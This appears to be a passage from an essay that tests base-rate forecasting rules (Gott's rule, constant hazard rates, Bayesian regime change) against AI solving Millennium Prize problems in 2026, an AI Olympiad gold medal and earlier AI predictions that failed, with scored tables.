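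The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. An AI had solved another of them ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

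### One record, several base rates

At the end of 2024, the Riemann hypothesis was 165 years old. Gott's rule gave it a chance of 2/167, or 1.2%, of being resolved within two years, which scores −6.4.

The forecaster could have asked instead whether anyone would solve any of the six open prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one other in the 24 years since the institute announced the list. The rule that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for a record with an independently chosen start gives 1 − (24/26)², or 15%, and scores −2.8. So whether this kind of reasoning looks poor or respectable after the events of 2026 depends on which question she picked. Some of the difference is legitimate, because six problems offer more chances than one. But grouping the problems also changes the forecast for each one. If all six are equally likely to be solved, 15% for the group implies 2.6% for the Riemann hypothesis,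 more than twice what its own age implied.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland rejects the figure of one solution in 25 years. He argues that the problems are about 100 years old on average, so the record goes back much further than the prize. Seven problems of that age make 700 problem-years with one solution, which gives only a 3.3% chance that any of the other six will be solved within two years. Unlike the 24-year record, this count includes years before 2000, when solving a problem would have kept it off the prize's list.

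The 15% was the chance of at least one solution. The same calculation gave a 1.7% chance of two or more by the end of 2026.

| Question at the end of 2024 | Basis of the forecast | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Gott's rule from 2019 | 17% | Yes | −2.6 |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Gott's rule from 1959 | 1.5% | Yes | −6.0 |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Experts, in October 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | −3.5 |
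| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Superforecasters, in October 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | −5.4 |
| Riemann hypothesis proved by the end of 2026 | Gott's rule from 1859 | 1.2% | Yes | −6.4 |
| Any prize problem solved by the end of 2026 | One solution in 24 years | 15% | Yes | −2.8 |
| Any prize problem solved by the end of 2026 | One solution in 700 problem-years | 3.3% | Yes | −4.9 |
| Any prize problem solved by the end of 2026 | Researchers surveyed in December 2024 | 4.5% | Yes | −4.5 |
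| P versus NP settled by the end of 2026 | Gott's rule from 1971 | 3.6% | Not by early December | −0.05 |

The researchers' 4.5% is calculated from the median date of about 2054 that Todd reports, using a constant hazard rate. The survey covered only solutions by AI, so the comparison is approximate. P versus NP, the last question in the table, is another prize problem. It is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

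In all these outcomes, a proof counts as soon as someone releases a correct one. The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and it took about seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland read the rules and gave only a 2% chance that by 2027 the institute would recognise a solution in which AI had substantially helped, compared with 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2% may well prove sound even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

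### How long conjectures stay open

The forecaster could also have looked at how long other conjectures lasted. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78. Such a list makes the typical wait look too short because it leaves out conjectures that are still open.

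Two writers for *New Scientist* had only 18 solved problems to work from in 2010, when they estimated that P versus NP had about an even chance of being settled by 2024. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to improve on this with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 open. A constant 1% chance of an open conjecture being settled each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data about as well as anything else they tried.

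At that constant rate, the Riemann hypothesis had a 2% chance of being resolved by the end of 2026, the same as a conjecture from 2023, and the forecast scores −5.7. That rate also gives an 11% chance that at least one of six prize problems is resolved within two years, and an 81% chance for at least one of the 84 open conjectures.

Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being settled by 2024, which seems to be a mistake. At 1% a year, 41% is the chance of a solution in the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, but 41 of those years had already passed without one. The chance for the remaining 12 years is 11%. They mention allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, but growth of 1.8% a year, their estimate for world population, would raise the 11% only to about 13%. P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024, so their 41% scores −0.8 and the corrected 11% scores −0.2.

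They had little faith in the forecast themselves. Their list probably lacked many conjectures that were resolved within a few decades, and the number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, so no fixed rate could describe the whole record. They concluded that mathematics had changed too much, and there was too little data, for a meaningful answer.

### A change in who does the mathematics

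Hisano and Sornette were worried about gradual growth in the number of human mathematicians. In 2026 there was a regime change, meaning that the process that produces the events changed, so the past rate no longer applies. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle, whereas people can train only so many mathematicians in a decade.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open prize problems on 1 September. The company started with about 100 agents, increased the number to as many as 10,000 at once, and ran them for about 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of work in under four days, or as many hours as one person works in 440 years. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but a forecaster who counts calendar years gives those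 four days the same weight as any other four days since 1859.

She could not have seen the change coming by studying the record more carefully. Consider two hypotheses in 2024, that mathematics will carry on as before and that a new process will begin in 2025. Both give exactly the same probability to everything that happened up to 2024. By Bayes' rule, the record therefore can't favour either, and a record ten times as long couldn't either. The chance of a regime change has to come from other evidence:

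P(proof) = (1 − q) × 1.2% + q × r

Here q is the chance that a new process begins in time, and r is the chance that it then produces a proof by the deadline. Setting both at 20% would have been hard to justify, but it would have raised her forecast for the Riemann hypothesis from 1.2% to 5% and her score from −6.4 to −4.3.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself prove that the process has changed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Those mathematicians are still working through it. If it is right, the old process also produced a proof at about this time.

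The number of results is much better evidence. According to Williams, AI first solved a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. AI solved two prize problems within three months, while people had solved only one in the previous 26 years.

### What outside evidence could have shown

Some evidence about the new process was already public at the end of 2024. Besides DeepMind's near miss at the Olympiad, OpenAI's o3 model had just scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%. Both tests use problems with known answers, so a forecaster could reasonably doubt that success on them would lead to new proofs.

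Stronger signs came in 2025. Early that year, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AI might be a year and a half from solving a prize problem. Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else, and his 40% forecast for 2030 was about twice the median for both experts and superforecasters. He had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he couldn't do that from any record of past proofs. Todd adds that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

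Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 research problems in 2025. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, says a specialist might have obtained any one of these results within months. But no specialist works on 67 problems in several fields at once, and this breadth suggests that the process itself was different.

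People with all this evidence still mostly expected a longer wait. In June 2026 the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question requires publication in a journal. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than before. Alpöge released the proof three months later. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the September attempt on the prize problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

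Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The prize's record alone, by then two solutions in 26 years, implied at most 3.5%. The superforecasters' knowledge of AI added about 1.5 points on the logarithmic scale, but they still thought another solution was unlikely.

### Predicted events that did not arrive

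Most of the questions so far are interesting because something surprising happened, so a test made up of them favors the boldest forecasts. To correct for this, the test should also include events that people confidently predicted but that did not happen on time.

AI has a long list of failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or possibly ten. Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed, and hospitals still need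 radiologists.

| Predicted event | Probability under Gott's rule | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any human work by 1985 | 69% (asked in 1965, counting from 1956) | No | −1.7 |
| AI makes radiologists unnecessary by 2021 | 56% (asked in 2016, counting from 2012) | No | −1.2 |
| P versus NP settled by 2024 | 23% (asked in 2012, counting from 1971) | No | −0.4 |

Gott's rule was too optimistic about general AI in 1965 because the effort was young, which is also why it did well on the Olympiad. Over these three questions plus Olympiad gold from 2019, and the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP by 2026, it scores about −12 in total, compared with −6 for answering 50% every time. The Riemann hypothesis accounts for about half of the rule's total, but the rule also does slightly worse than answering 50% on the other five questions combined.

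Davidson's central estimate, which uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, would have given Simon's prediction a 6% chance and scored −0.1. Someone who had believed Simon and given his prediction a 95% chance would have scored −4.3. Davidson's better score is not a real success, because he chose 1/300 in 2021, when he knew that AGI had not arrived by 1985.

Bold predictions have often failed more recently as well. Of the five that the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of Olympiad gold came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. A failed forecast may also be late rather than wrong altogether. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts held up quite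 well if "six months" was read as anything from six to 18 months.

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress but overestimated some other technologies. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Someone who had seen only their AI forecasts might have concluded that experts are too cautious about technology in general. Raising the carbon capture forecasts to correct for this would have made them even less accurate.
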